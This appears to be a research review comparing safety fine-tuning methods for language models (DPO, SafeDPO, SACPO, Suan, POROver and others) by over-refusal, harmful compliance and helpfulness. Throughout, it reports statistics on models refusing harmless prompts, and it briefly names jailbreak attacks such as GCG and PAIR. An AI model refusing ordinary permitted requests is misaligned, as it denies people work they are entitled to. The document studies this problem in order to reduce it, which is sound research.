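SACPO wrongly refused four fewer prompts than DPO-HARMLESS and gave nine fewer harmful answers. The gap in over-refusal is 1.6 points and the gap in harmful compliance is 4.5 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 3.7 if the two models' errors are independent. This is mild evidence for SACPO, but the two gaps combined are only about 1.6 standard errors.

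Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise, but Kim and colleagues published only totals. If SACPO failed only on prompts where DPO-HARMLESS also failed, the nine-answer gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If instead DPO-HARMLESS alone failed on 17 prompts and SACPO alone on 8, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

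The evidence for P-SACPO is slightly stronger. It refused 3 harmless prompts, compared with 10 for DPO-HARMLESS, and gave 6 fewer harmful answers. A refusal gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but the table includes several methods, so one of them is likely to look this good by luck.

Even if the lead is real, two-stage training might not be the cause. The SACPO and P-SACPO models were the ones Wachi and colleagues released, so they had a different training history from the DPO models and used settings chosen by their developers. In Wachi and colleagues' tests, plain DPO on the harmlessness ordering with β = 0.01, instead of the 0.1 used here, was about as harmless as the best SACPO models. That version of DPO might also close the nine-answer gap on XSTest, but its over-refusal rate is unknown.

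SACPO's lead over DPO-HARMLESS was also larger on prompts like those in its training data. Its harmless ratio was 12 points higher on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, judged by GPT-4, but only 4.5 points higher on XSTest, judged by GPT-5.1. The leads of Safe RLHF and P-SACPO also shrank, from 13 and 10 points to 3 points each. The change of judge may account for some of this. SafeDPO's lead grew from 16 points to 18.5.

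### What SafeDPO gains for its extra refusals

SafeDPO's extra refusals fall mostly on harmful requests, rather than on all requests equally. If DPO-HARMLESS were made to refuse a random 8.75% of all requests, its over-refusal would rise to 12.4%, the same as SafeDPO's, but its harmful compliance would fall only from 18.5% to 16.9%, compared with zero for SafeDPO.

The table doesn't show whether SafeDPO has a better frontier than plain DPO, because it includes no DPO model with about 12% over-refusal or near-zero harmful compliance to compare at equal safety. The obvious model to test is DPO-HARMLESS with SafeDPO's margin added. The margin raised that model's harmless ratio on the PKU prompts from 77% to 94%, but Kim and colleagues didn't report an XSTest result for it. Until someone does, SafeDPO's score is another point on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The developers' own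 conference poster describes its strict safety as coming "at the cost of conservativeness".

Whether a developer should prefer SafeDPO's tradeoff depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 alarming-sounding requests are harmful, then at the XSTest rates, replacing DPO-HARMLESS with SafeDPO would prevent about 18 harmful answers and add about 830 unnecessary refusals, or roughly 45 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If half the requests were harmful, it would prevent 925 harmful answers and add 420 unnecessary refusals.

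The study is weaker evidence about helpfulness than it seems. When both models answered a PKU prompt safely, GPT-5.1 preferred SafeDPO to DPO-HELPFUL by 62% to 38%. One would expect DPO-HELPFUL to win, since it was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, with none filtered out. Perhaps GPT-5.1 prefers more cautious answers even among those it considers safe, or DPO-HELPFUL's safe answers to dangerous questions are unusually poor. Ordinary instructions would test helpfulness more cleanly, but the study included none.

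### Eight base models

Cherednichenko and Klypa did test ordinary instructions. They chose eight open base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so that earlier preference training couldn't affect the results. They fine-tuned each model on the Alpaca instruction dataset, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. Their DPO baseline appears to use only safe-over-unsafe pairs, because they describe building its pairs from the yes/no safety labels.

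The over-refusal tests used 100 harmless prompts from XSTest and 1,320 hard prompts from OR-Bench. The harmful-compliance tests used harmful requests from Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. An automated judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests that includes advanced math and coding.

The table averages the paper's results over the eight models. The attack success column also averages the four sets of harmful requests.

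| Method | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Attack success | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (instruction fine-tuning only) | 4.2% | 1.9% | 41.8% | 3.72 |
| DPO | 25.3% | 31.7% | 6.1% | 3.36 |
| SafeDPO | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.6% | 2.01 |
| IPO | 7.1% | 4.0% | 26.1% | 3.55 |
| Suan | 7.4% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 3.88 |

On these averages, SafeDPO refuses about a third fewer harmless prompts than plain DPO on each test and gives fewer harmful answers. However, its Arena-Hard score is slightly below the 2.07 that the base models averaged before fine-tuning. Results differ widely between models, so the next table lists them by model, with DPO's result before the slash and SafeDPO's after it.

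| Starting model | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (%) | Attack success (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 37.4 / 16.1 | 45.4 / 26.7 | 9.8 / 1.9 | 2.99 / 1.84 |
| Falcon-3 | 22.4 / 15.6 | 29.1 / 10.9 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 3.89 / 2.45 |
| Llama-3.1 | 20.2 / 20.1 | 29.9 / 21.9 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 3.77 / 2.50 |
| Gemma-2 | 13.6 / 18.4 | 11.1 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 2.5 | 2.89 / 1.55 |
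| Qwen-3 | 23.2 / 16.0 | 34.6 / 19.4 | 3.3 / 6.7 | 3.82 / 1.67 |
| Yi-1.5 | 28.5 / 17.2 | 33.8 / 22.3 | 7.1 / 2.8 | 3.65 / 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 31.2 / 18.9 | 38.2 / 24.1 | 5.4 / 3.5 | 2.78 / 1.92 |
| OLMo-3 | 25.8 / 19.5 | 31.5 / 20.8 | 9.2 / 5.1 | 3.12 / 2.01 |

SafeDPO had lower rates than DPO for all three types of error on five models, although two of the three differences on Llama-3.1 were tiny. On Gemma-2 it refused more harmless prompts than DPO, and on Qwen-3 it refused fewer harmless prompts but answered twice as many harmful requests. On those two models, SafeDPO traded one type of error for another. It did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard for every model, scoring 1.55 to 2.50 against DPO's 2.78 to 3.89.

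A model can look safer because it has become worse at writing useful answers, so SafeDPO's five wins need a check on quality. SafeDPO's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 12 points lower than DPO's on Yi-1.5, 7 points lower on Mistral and 5 points lower on Llama-3.1. On DeepSeek-7B, DPO's accuracy collapsed to 19.7%, which is worse than guessing. OLMo-3 gives the cleanest comparison because the two methods had about the same MMLU accuracy, but SafeDPO still scored lower on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions, at 3.12 compared with 3.88 for DPO.

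SafeDPO compares best with DPO on Falcon-3. The two methods produced about the same rate of compliance with harmful requests, but SafeDPO's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 7 points lower on XSTest and 18 points lower on OR-Bench. MMLU accuracy barely differed. On tests of ordinary instructions, SafeDPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval (4.01 to 4.16) and higher on MT-Bench (4.15 to 3.79). These results would give SafeDPO a better tradeoff between safety and helpfulness than DPO if it had not scored 1.44 points lower on Arena-Hard.

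I can only guess at what makes Arena-Hard different. Cherednichenko and Klypa let models write up to 4,096 tokens there, compared with 512 on the other benchmarks, and always took the most likely next token. A model prone to repeating itself or becoming incoherent would do worse under those conditions. The requests are also harder, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains nothing like them.

### IPO and Suan in the same study

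IPO, whose squared loss aims for a finite gap, kept over-refusal close to the starting models' level and quality nearly intact, but its average attack success rate was still 26%. On Llama-3.1, IPO cut attack success from 46% to 11% while refusing only 4.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 2.5% of OR-Bench's. On Qwen-3, attack success fell only from 31% to 26%, so a single default gap evidently doesn't suit every model.

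A developer could weaken DPO's effect by sending a random share of requests to the DPO model and the rest to the starting model. Sending 14% to the DPO model would match IPO's 7.1% over-refusal rate on XSTest, but 37% of attacks would succeed, compared with 26% for IPO. IPO therefore does better than this mixture, though a DPO model trained with different settings might too.

Suan does better still by this test. A mixture would need 84% DPO to match its attack success rate of 11.7%, and would then refuse 22% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with Suan's 7.4%. Suan also scored higher than every other method on Arena-Hard. But it learns from ordinary chosen/rejected pairs, without separate labels for helpfulness and safety, so the best trade-off in the study came from a different loss rather than from an objective that uses both kinds of label.

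The comparison gave Suan some advantages. Cherednichenko and Klypa used the published default settings for DPO, IPO and SafeDPO but tuned Suan's on Llama-3.1, using three benchmarks that also appear in the final comparison (XSTest, Malicious Instruct and AlpacaEval). Tuning the margin probably didn't help Suan much, since across the five values they tried, XSTest over-refusal ranged only from 7.0% to 9.1% and Malicious Instruct attack success from 9.8% to 12.3%. The default settings may have had a larger effect by hurting the other methods, since nobody had chosen them for these models.

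One table in the paper is a stronger reason for caution. It gives AlpacaEval scores for models trained on HH-RLHF instead of PKU-SafeRLHF. Each of its 32 scores for preference-trained models equals, to the last printed digit, the corresponding PKU-SafeRLHF score multiplied by a constant that depends only on the method. The constant is 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Training eight different models on a new dataset would not normally scale all their scores by the same factor. The paper doesn't explain this, or how SafeDPO could train on HH-RLHF, which has no safety labels for individual responses.

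The over-refusal and attack success results don't show an obvious pattern of this kind, and the HH-RLHF scores are not used in the main comparison. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the paper's other numbers until someone reruns the experiments with the published code.

### Why the two studies disagree about SafeDPO

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Kim and colleagues | Cherednichenko and Klypa |
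|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO trained on | harmlessness ordering | safe-over-unsafe pairs |
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | eight base models, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions |
| Preference training | 3 passes, learning rate 0.000001 | 1 pass, peak learning rate 0.0002, small set of added parameters |
| Harmless prompts | 250 from XSTest | 100 from XSTest, 1,320 from OR-Bench |
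| Plain DPO's over-refusal on XSTest | 4% | 25.3% |
| SafeDPO's over-refusal on XSTest | 12.4% | 17.7% |

SafeDPO's rate is fairly similar in the two studies, but plain DPO's differs by a factor of six, so the studies disagree mostly because of the baseline.

The choice of pairs could explain much of this. Safe-over-unsafe pairs never compare the helpful safe answer (B) in the household-chemicals example with the refusal (C), so a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. SafeDPO also trains on pairs of two safe responses, ordered by helpfulness, so a refusal can be the rejected response in at least some of its pairs. If so, SafeDPO should refuse less than DPO trained on safe-over-unsafe pairs, as Cherednichenko and Klypa found.

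DPO-HARMLESS also trains on pairs of two safe responses. The BeaverTails annotation guide ranks an answer with useful advice as safer than a flat refusal, and if the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K follow the same guide, refusals also lose in some of its harmlessness pairs. DPO-HARMLESS lacks SafeDPO's margin, which gives extra weight to safe-over-unsafe pairs. Both differences could make it refuse less than SafeDPO, as it did in Kim and colleagues' test.

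This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. The starting models could matter too. In the second study, DPO's over-refusal on XSTest ranged from 13.6% on Gemma-2 to 37.4% on Mistral-12B with the same data and loss. Kim and colleagues' DPO models were fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF responses before preference training, whereas the second study's eight base models had been fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions. The second study also used a learning rate 200 times higher. Training a small set of added parameters usually calls for a higher rate, but the default β and Δ may not work the same way under it.

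Chance is a less likely explanation. With only 100 XSTest prompts, the difference between two methods on a single model has a standard error of about 6 points. SafeDPO's average lead over DPO across the eight models is 7.6 points on XSTest and 11.1 on OR-Bench, each with a standard error of about 3 points based on the variation between models. Neither study repeated its over-refusal tests with new random seeds, but seed effects are probably small by comparison. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two sets of models trained with DPO on three seeds each had standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 points on OR-Bench's hard prompts. Variation of that size couldn't explain an 11-point gap, but it could easily explain SACPO's 1.6-point lead.

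Plain DPO looks like a stronger baseline when trained on the harmlessness ordering, and SafeDPO has not beaten that baseline on both errors. Settling the question would require training DPO on both sets of pairs, as well as SafeDPO, from the same starting model.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Some newer DPO variants have been tested for over-refusal but address different problems. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a weighted form of DPO to teach a model which instructions take priority when they conflict. On XSTest, the model trained with standard DPO refused 99% of unsafe prompts but answered only 41.2% of harmless ones. A model trained with one weighted version refused 97% and answered 53.5%.

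The paper describes its variants as points on a trade-off, each improving in one respect and getting worse in the other. That may understate how well this version did. It answered 31 more harmless prompts than DPO and refused four fewer unsafe ones. The gain is almost three standard errors, and the loss is about one and a half. Another weighted version refused only 91% of unsafe prompts and answered 55.6% of harmless ones. Compared with the first version, it refused 12 fewer unsafe prompts and answered only about five more harmless ones, which looks like a poor trade-off. Both versions still leave more than 40% of harmless prompts unanswered, far worse than any model in Kim and colleagues' table.

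*DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects a subset of preference pairs for DPO to train on, uses XSTest to check that its lower attack success doesn't simply come from refusing more. It counts each partial refusal as half a refusal, whereas Kim and colleagues count it as a full one. If all 31 of SafeDPO's refusals were partial, its over-refusal rate would be 6.2% under this rule instead of 12.4%. Kim and colleagues don't report how many were partial, so the actual effect is unknown, but the difference in scoring is another reason not to compare over-refusal rates across papers.

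Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, asked a question that comes before any of these comparisons, which is whether a dataset needs a special objective at all. They sort pairs by whether the preferred response is worse or better on a separate score, such as cost. Learning from the "worse" pairs tends to raise the average cost, and learning from the others lowers it. Their test adds up the cost differences on each side:

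$$\rho = \frac{\text{total cost difference over pairs whose preferred response has the lower cost}}{\text{total cost difference over pairs whose preferred response has the higher cost}}.$$

If ρ is at least 1, plain DPO should not raise the average cost, at least for small updates. In the chemicals example with the helpfulness ordering, only the preference for B over D favors the lower-cost reply, with a cost difference of 2. The cost differences for the other five preferences add up to 12, so ρ is 0.17, and plain DPO should make the model more harmful. The ideal model for that ordering does give harmful answers more often than the reference model, 73% compared with 50%.

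Liu and Yan conclude that the PKU-SafeRLHF data are self-correcting, and they observed negligible change in cost even when they increased the share of conflicting pairs. If so, plain DPO would need no safety constraint on the dataset that SafeDPO and SACPO were built around. But when Kim and colleagues trained DPO on the helpfulness ordering of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the share of safe responses fell from 45.5% to 37.6%. Both findings could be right if the two groups used different orderings or measured harm differently. Even when ρ is above 1, the test covers only average cost, so a model that refuses everything would pass.

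When ρ is below 1, Liu and Yan's CoDPO gives less weight to pairs whose preferred response has the higher cost. They report that it keeps cost down while preserving more of what DPO learns than other constrained and multi-objective methods do. Their main comparison covers only datasets where ρ indicates a need for intervention, which excludes PKU-SafeRLHF, and it uses criteria such as response length and correctness.

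CoDPO's weighting might even encourage refusals. In the chemicals example, the refusal has a lower cost than the helpful safe answer, so the rule reduces the weight of the pair B over C, even though both replies are safe. That pair, the only one in which a safe answer beats the refusal, would keep about 36% of its weight under the simplest version of the weighting.

### Methods with no over-refusal test

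There appear to be no published results for C-DPO, MODPO, BFPO, or C-DPO's one-shot relatives MoCAN and PeCAN on harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals. Each of the five has beaten some version of plain DPO on harmfulness, helpfulness or both, but an objective that reduced harmful answers by refusing more would also have done well in most of those tests. BSO hasn't been tested on such prompts either, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare it with plain DPO.

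BFPO comes closest to a fair test because it trained partly on ordinary instructions and kept its helpfulness on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zhang and colleagues also tried four sets of target gaps between the responses in a pair. The share of harmless responses stayed between 94.25% and 95.47%, while the helpfulness score ranged from 9.00 to 13.33. The widest gaps gained about 0.2 points of harmlessness over the chosen setting but lost a third of the helpfulness. With those gaps, BFPO was less helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness data alone, which scored 10.99, so the comparison depends on the setting chosen. The paper reports no over-refusal rate for any of the four settings, so the lost helpfulness might reflect extra refusals or worse answers.

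## Can plain DPO match them with better data or regularization?

Plain DPO can probably match the constrained objectives on over-refusal if its training data include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, or if its loss limits how far the model drifts. It is less clear whether it can do so without complying with more harmful requests. No published experiment seems to compare an augmented or regularized DPO model with SafeDPO or SACPO at equal rates of harmful compliance.

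### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Over-refusal also appears in training without preference pairs or a constraint. For *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording. The two refusal rates rose together during training. Partway through, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary prompt.

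The paper attributes this to similarity between prompts. A training step on one prompt changes the model's behavior on another roughly in proportion to how much their gradients (the parameter changes that training on each prompt would produce) overlap. The gradients of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes overlapped heavily throughout training, so training the model to refuse the first kind also trained it to refuse the second.

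To see how this affects data mixing, suppose each training step on refusing a harmful prompt raises the model's tendency to refuse harmful prompts by 1 and harmless look-alikes by 0.8. Also suppose each step on answering a look-alike lowers its tendency to refuse harmful prompts by 0.8 and look-alikes by 1.

| Steps on harmful prompts | Steps on look-alikes | Tendency to refuse harmful prompts | Tendency to refuse look-alikes |
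|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 28 | 22 | about 10 | about 0 |

Adding harmless look-alike prompts removes the over-refusal but also undoes most of the safety training. Meeting both goals takes far more harmful and harmless data. If the overlap were 0.4 instead of 0.8, about 12 harmful and 5 harmless steps would be enough. Real training is not this linear, but the example suggests why adding harmless prompts can make a model less safe, a problem *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports in earlier attempts.

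Its own method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and safe look-alikes to reduce their overlap. This stage uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 look-alikes. The paper reports less over-refusal with safety preserved. But the 250 look-alikes are XSTest's safe prompts, and XSTest is also one of the paper's five over-refusal benchmarks, so only the other four are independent tests.

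Pan, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, likewise link over-refusal to prompts near the boundary between what a model treats as safe and unsafe. Cleaner labels alone may not fix this, since *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless queries.

### Adding pairs in which the refusal loses

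The most direct test of better data comes from Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*. Their method targets models that are already safe but refuse too much, and it builds two sets of preference pairs:

1. For harmless prompts, the researchers ran the target model on alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench and kept those it refused. The refusal became the rejected response. GPT-4o wrote eight alternatives, the researchers removed any that refused, and a reward model picked the most helpful one as the chosen response.
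2. For toxic prompts, GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The researchers kept a prompt only if a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated at least one response clearly safe and another clearly unsafe. The safest became the chosen response and the least safe the rejected one.

The first set supplies comparisons that PKU-SafeRLHF mostly lacks, in which a useful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a refusal. The second set keeps the model from learning to answer every prompt.

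Karaman and colleagues first changed the supervised fine-tuning data, then added the preference pairs. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and safe responses from an older model, GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Safe responses selected from GPT-4o's | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| The same, followed by POROver's preference pairs | 82.1% | 17.9% |

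Karaman and colleagues report that safety stayed comparable through both changes. The larger gain came from better-written responses to toxic prompts, before any preference training, although reaching high safety with GPT-4o's responses took a larger dataset. The wording of refusals seems to matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also changes the refusals, adding an explanation of why the model declines, and reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal.

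The evaluation overlaps with the training in two ways. Llama Guard 2 picked the winning responses to toxic prompts and also judged the final model's safety. The researchers removed OR-Bench's test prompts from the training pool, but Mixtral had written the prompts in both sets. XSTest is a more independent check because people wrote its prompts. Two of the researchers labeled the XSTest responses by hand, and their rates differed from the automatic ones by one or two points.

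POROver works with any preference method, so these results don't depend on a special safety objective, though they don't rule one out. SafeDPO would keep POROver's harmless pairs unchanged, since both responses are safe and the more helpful one is already preferred. A developer could add the same pairs to SafeDPO, although its margin would reduce their relative weight.

In Zhang and colleagues' BFPO experiments, plain DPO became far less safe when ordinary instructions were added to its safety data, whereas IPO stayed fairly safe on the same mixture. We can infer little about POROver's recipe from this comparison because those instructions were not look-alikes, but it does show that the loss affects how much safety a model retains when the data is mixed.

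FalseReject, cited in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026), is a public data resource for reducing over-refusal through structured reasoning.

### Suan: smaller pushes and a separate pull

Better regularization can also reduce over-refusal without new data. Suan, the method of Cherednichenko and Klypa, had about the same over-refusal as IPO in their tests and far less than DPO or SafeDPO. It trains on one chosen/rejected ordering with the loss

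$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ -\log \sigma\Big( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau \Big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh \frac{d_\theta(y)}{2} \Big],$$

where $d_\theta(y)$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model. The left-hand term favors the chosen response, and the sum pulls each response back towards its reference probability.

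In DPO, a pair's weight depends on how much training has changed the model, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model already orders it correctly. In Suan, the weight depends on which response is currently more likely under the model. Suan adds a setting τ where SafeDPO subtracts its margin Δ, so Suan stops adjusting the model on a pair sooner, while SafeDPO keeps adjusting it on safety pairs for longer.

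| Safe response before training | DPO weight | SafeDPO weight, Δ = 10 | Suan weight, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times less likely than the harmful one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Equally likely | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 25 times more likely than the harmful one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

The second term also differs from DPO's regularization, which applies only to the gap between the two responses. DPO can let both probabilities fall, as in likelihood displacement, whereas Suan's term directly penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability. The strength of its pull is $\beta(\sigma(d_\theta(y)) - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which never exceeds β/2, so it can't outweigh the preference term on pairs the model gets badly wrong. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that this prevented the drift they had seen with DPO and SafeDPO on Gemma-2.

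The two terms balance at a finite gap. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and training can move their probabilities independently. At τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the settings Cherednichenko and Klypa chose, the loss is lowest when the chosen response is about 13 times as likely as the rejected one. The ratio is about 90 at β = 0.01 and 2.7 at β = 1. For a pair labeled only one way, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

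β therefore ought to work as a reliable dial, and in the paper's sweep on Llama-3.1 it did. Raising β steadily moved Suan closer to the reference model, unlike DPO and SafeDPO. Suan refused fewer harmless prompts and gave more helpful answers than both at every value tested. The sweep covered one model, and neither it nor the separate sweep of τ removed a term from the loss, so it isn't clear which term accounts for the lower over-refusal.

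However, across eight models and four sets of harmful prompts, Suan answered more harmful requests than SafeDPO in all 32 comparisons and more than DPO in 31. A finite gap would have this effect because it leaves harmful answers some probability. The starting models also answered many harmful requests, so staying close to them preserves some of that behavior.

Response length may add to the problem. The formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fall as responses get longer. A 30-token refusal will usually be far more likely than any particular 200-token harmful answer, even if the model answers harmfully most of the time. If the code follows the formula, Suan gives such a pair almost no weight. That would limit over-refusal, because the model gets little training on short refusals, but it would also leave harmful behavior in place. Testing Suan with per-token average probabilities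 would show whether length matters.

### B-DPO: rebalancing the two responses

DPO raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with equal force. B-DPO, from the paper in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that pairs with unequal ties to the prompt made models less safe, changes that split. It measures the tie between a prompt x and a response y by their mutual information,

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x),$$

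where H is the model's average uncertainty about each next token, first without the prompt and then with it. A high value means the prompt makes the response much more predictable. The method then multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x,y_l)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha + I(x,y_l)^\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\, I(x,y_w)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha + I(x,y_l)^\alpha}.$$

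These weights are unrelated to λ, the penalty on harm. The response that the model already connects more strongly with the prompt gets the smaller weight. With the paper's setting of α = 1.5, a chosen response with twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected one gets 1.48. A scaling factor then restores the overall size of DPO's update. With unequal weights, Z(x) no longer cancels, so B-DPO does not target the ideal model from the DPO derivation.

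Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, half from queries they classed as safe and half from unsafe ones. For the unsafe queries, they used only pairs that prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. Their DPO baseline presumably used the same mixture, so it would have had more harmless data than many other DPO baselines. The table gives the share of safe responses for DPO, SafeDPO and B-DPO, in that order. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, GCG adds optimized strings of text to harmful prompts, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite them.

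| Starting model | StrongReject (%) | XSTest, unsafe prompts (%) | GCG attack (%) | PAIR attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 84.0 / 86.5 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 80.5 / 84.5 | 93.5 / 90.9 / 98.6 | 76 / 68 / 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3 / 72.2 / 73.5 | 79.0 / 81.5 / 82.5 | 65.3 / 46.7 / 81.8 | 72 / 78 / 80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.9 / 80.5 / 85.6 | 82.0 / 85.5 / 87.5 | 90.5 / 79.2 / 90.9 | 56 / 52 / 58 |

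B-DPO had the highest score in every column. Some of its leads amount to only a few prompts, since PAIR used 50 and XSTest has 200 unsafe ones, but the consistency across three models is encouraging. SafeDPO did slightly better than DPO on StrongReject and worse against GCG on all three models, so its extra labels and margin brought no clear gain in safety here.

An ablation in the B-DPO paper makes the size of B-DPO's gain less certain. On Qwen2-7B, adding only the scaling factor to DPO raised the StrongReject score from 84.0% to 86.6%. But without the balancing weights, that factor equals 1 and the method is plain DPO, so unless the run still used those weights to compute the factor, the 2.6-point rise reflects variation between training runs.

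B-DPO has no published over-refusal rate. Its XSTest results cover only the unsafe prompts, and the general benchmarks on which it scored close to DPO, such as grade-school math, don't measure over-refusal. Its weights could plausibly reduce over-refusal, since the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response on unsafe queries. B-DPO would then raise the probability of refusals less strongly and lower the probability of harmful answers more strongly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

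### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, split DPO's single comparison into two tasks. They analyze DPO's gradients and conclude that its loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, so once the harmful answer is unlikely enough, the push towards the refusal fades too, even if the model hasn't learned to refuse.

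Their method, DOOR, trains the two sides separately:

- Robust refusal training teaches the model to refuse even after it has already produced part of a harmful answer. This matters because an attacker can supply the opening words of such an answer and let the model continue.
- Targeted unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful content itself.

Neither task rewards answering a harmless question, so any protection against over-refusal has to come from ordinary data in the training mix. The paper compares attack success and XSTest refusal rates with DPO's on two models, but the refusal rates are hard to interpret as over-refusal. The original models score 0.41 to 0.42, and the appendix describes 350 safe XSTest queries, though the suite has only 250 safe prompts. One possible explanation is that the rate also covers unsafe prompts. A model that refused all 200 unsafe prompts and none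 of the 250 safe ones would then score 0.44, so a score near 0.42 would be good. If the rate covers only safe prompts, the original models refuse about two in five harmless questions. Without recalculating the rate on the safe prompts alone, we can't tell whether a change in it is better or worse.

### When separate labels add something

SafeDPO's pair rule prepares the data by swapping and dropping pairs, and SafeDPO with Δ = 0 is then plain DPO on the resulting ordering. Annotators could produce that ordering directly if instructed to choose the safe response over the unsafe one, and the more helpful one when both are safe. A developer who knows the desired trade-off before collecting data therefore doesn't need separate labels during training, even for conflict pairs.

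Separate scores are valuable when the trade-off may change. In the household-chemicals example, the replies were a full harmful answer (A), a helpful safe answer (B), a refusal (C) and a poor harmful answer (D). Ranking them by r − λc gives four different orderings:

| λ | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A, B, D, C |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | B, A, C, D |
| 3/4 to 2 | B, C, A, D |
| Above 2 | C, B, D, A |

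One set of reward and cost scores can produce all four training sets, whereas a single ordering gives only one. Adding harmless prompts changes how readily the model refuses overall, but it can't reverse the preference in a conflict pair or distinguish a minor harm from a severe one. Yes/no safety labels give the ranking for λ between 3/4 and 2, apart from the dropped pair A and D, but can't produce the other three rankings.

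Labels also let a developer check the data before training, for example by counting how many pairs compare two safe responses and collecting more if there are too few.

Separate labels add little on harmless prompts. Almost every response is safe, so the model can learn what it needs from the helpfulness ranking, and POROver's pairs require only a check on whether the response refused. Changing Suan's β or the share of harmless pairs in the mix also adjusts how cautious the model becomes, without separate labels.

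The missing experiment would train plain DPO and SafeDPO on the same PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, with the same POROver-style pairs added in several proportions. It would need to test DPO with both the harmlessness ordering and the safe-over-unsafe ordering, because the choice between them seems to have greatly changed DPO's over-refusal rate in earlier studies. Including Suan would show whether its milder updates still help once the data contain enough harmless prompts.
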